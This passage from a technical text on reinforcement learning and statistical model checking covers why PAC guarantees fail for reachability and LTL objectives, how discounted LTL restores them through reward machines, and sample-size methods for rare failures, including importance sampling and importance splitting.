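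The check in step 3 doesn't need p_min. An engineer who knows the set of states can bound η from the data with a chosen confidence, compute B from the estimated model and keep sampling until η < 1/B. If the policy reaches the target with probability 1 from every state, the check eventually succeeds. Without p_min, however, the engineer can't know beforehand how long it will take, or whether a check that has not yet succeeded ever will.

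### Learning with a guarantee

Rare transitions also limit training. A learning algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, with high probability, it outputs a nearly optimal policy after a number of samples that depends only on the size of the MDP, the tolerance and the required confidence. PAC algorithms exist for discounted rewards.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that none exists for plain reachability. In their example, an agent has two actions. One leads to the goal with probability p and the other leads to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise, the agent stays where it is. The right action, repeated, reaches the goal with probability 1, and the wrong one never does. Until the agent has seen one of these rare transitions, it can only guess which action is right. To be correct with probability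 1 − δ, it needs at least

ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 if p is 0.001 and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The bound holds even if the agent can sample any action in any state it likes.

Yang and colleagues extend this result to all of linear temporal logic (LTL). A formula is PAC-learnable only if, for some fixed N, the first N steps of a run always determine whether the run satisfies it. "The light is on for the next two steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the goal" and "never hit an obstacle" do not. In the same year, Alur and colleagues independently proved the impossibility result for safety, with an argument that also covers reachability. When Yang and colleagues tested published algorithms, including the one by Bozkurt and colleagues, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

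There are ways around the impossibility result. With a deadline, finitely many steps determine whether a run reaches the target. An algorithm can instead report the best interval it has found so far, though this may be as wide as 0 to 1. The engineer can also supply facts about the environment. The 2014 algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues gives upper and lower bounds on Pmax that are correct with a chosen probability, if given p_min and upper limits on the numbers of states and actions. The algorithm by Palasamudram and colleagues starts without such facts and refines its estimates of them at each stage. Its policies become optimal in the limit, but the impossibility result rules out a general guarantee after any fixed number of samples.

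D'Argenio and colleagues sample many policies by representing each as a 32-bit number, from which a hash function calculates an action for every state. Testing many of these policies gives a lower bound on the best achievable value, and hence on how far a trained policy falls short of it. It gives no upper bound, because a better policy may remain untested.

### Discounted linear temporal logic

Discounting also changes whether a PAC algorithm exists for temporal logic. In 2023, Alur and colleagues proved that one exists for discounted LTL. In this logic, a run that reaches a goal at step n scores λ^n, and a run that first becomes unsafe at step n scores 1 − λ^n. As in DCTL, "not" turns a score x into 1 − x, and "eventually" takes the highest discounted score along the run. "Or" takes the higher of two scores, and "next" multiplies the score from the following step by λ.

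Formulas can nest these operators, each with its own discount factor. For example, "eventually always upright" requires a robot to get up and stay up. A stretch of m upright steps starting at step n scores λ₁^n · (1 − λ₂^m), and the run's score is that of its highest-scoring stretch. With both factors at 0.99, a stretch of 100 steps starting at step 10 scores 0.573, while one of 50 steps starting at step 0 scores 0.395.

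The algorithm chooses a horizon of at least

log ε / log λ

steps, where λ is the largest discount factor in the formula. Later events then change the score by at most ε. For λ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. The algorithm expands the MDP so that each state also records which labels the run has seen so far, pays the formula's score as a reward at the horizon, and runs an existing PAC algorithm for problems with a deadline. The result is within 2ε of the best policy.

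*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) states a more general principle in its title. Roughly, an objective is computably continuous if a program can calculate, for any tolerance, how many initial steps of a run are enough to determine its score to within that tolerance.

The expansion is impractical because a single yes/no label over 459 steps gives more than 10^138 possible histories. But if all the operators share one discount factor, Alur and colleagues can replace the histories with a reward machine, a finite automaton that outputs rewards whose discounted sum equals the formula's score. For "A or B", the reward machine runs the machines for A and B side by side and tracks which is ahead. It drops the one behind once the lead exceeds the most that one could still gain. Standard reinforcement learning can then train a policy on these rewards.

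When the discount factors differ, the best policy may need unlimited memory, because the best time to switch subgoals can depend on how long the run has lasted. Alur and colleagues list computing an optimal policy in this case as an open problem, even when the MDP is known. Checking a fixed policy is much easier. The program simulates each run up to the horizon, scores it and averages the scores, using the same number of runs as for discounted reachability.

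A learning algorithm can satisfy the PAC guarantee without finding out which action reaches the goal. In the earlier example of the agent with two actions, if p is one in a million and γ = 0.99, the right action has a discounted value of 0.0001 and the wrong one has a value of 0. Every policy is therefore within 0.0001 of the best.

### Rare failures

An error of 0.01 is too large when a requirement limits failures to one run in 10,000. If no failure occurs, about 46,000 runs are enough to show with 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.0001, by the same calculation as for the gate. Using Hoeffding's inequality to estimate the probability to within 0.0001 would take 265 million runs at the same confidence. For a limit of one in a million, 4.6 million runs without a failure are enough.

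Brázdil and colleagues call rare events one of the most important difficulties for simulation-based methods and name two remedies, importance sampling and importance splitting. Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulator and gives each one less weight to compensate. For example, a program could simulate the patrol robot with a collision probability of 0.01 per step instead of 0.0001. A collision at step k then counts as

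(0.0001/0.01) · (0.9999/0.99)^(k−1)

instead of 1, which keeps the expected result correct. For the probability of a collision within 100 steps, this reduces the number of runs needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 140. But the program must know the true probabilities to calculate the weights, so the method does not work on a black-box simulator.

Importance splitting copies runs that get close to a failure and continues each copy separately. It doesn't require the transition probabilities, but the simulator must be able to restart from a saved state, and the engineer needs a measure of how close a state is to failure. Such a measure can be hard to find for a neural policy, because the network may fail in situations that look harmless.

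With discounting, even a common failure can be rare in the sample if it happens late. Suppose a robot always crashes at step 1,000 because its memory fills up. At γ = 0.99, the discounted failure value is 0.00004. If runs are cut off at 688 steps, none of them reaches the crash. With random deadlines, only one run in 23,000 lasts long enough, so a sample of 26,500 runs contains about one crash on average. A single undiscounted run of 1,000 steps would have shown the crash.
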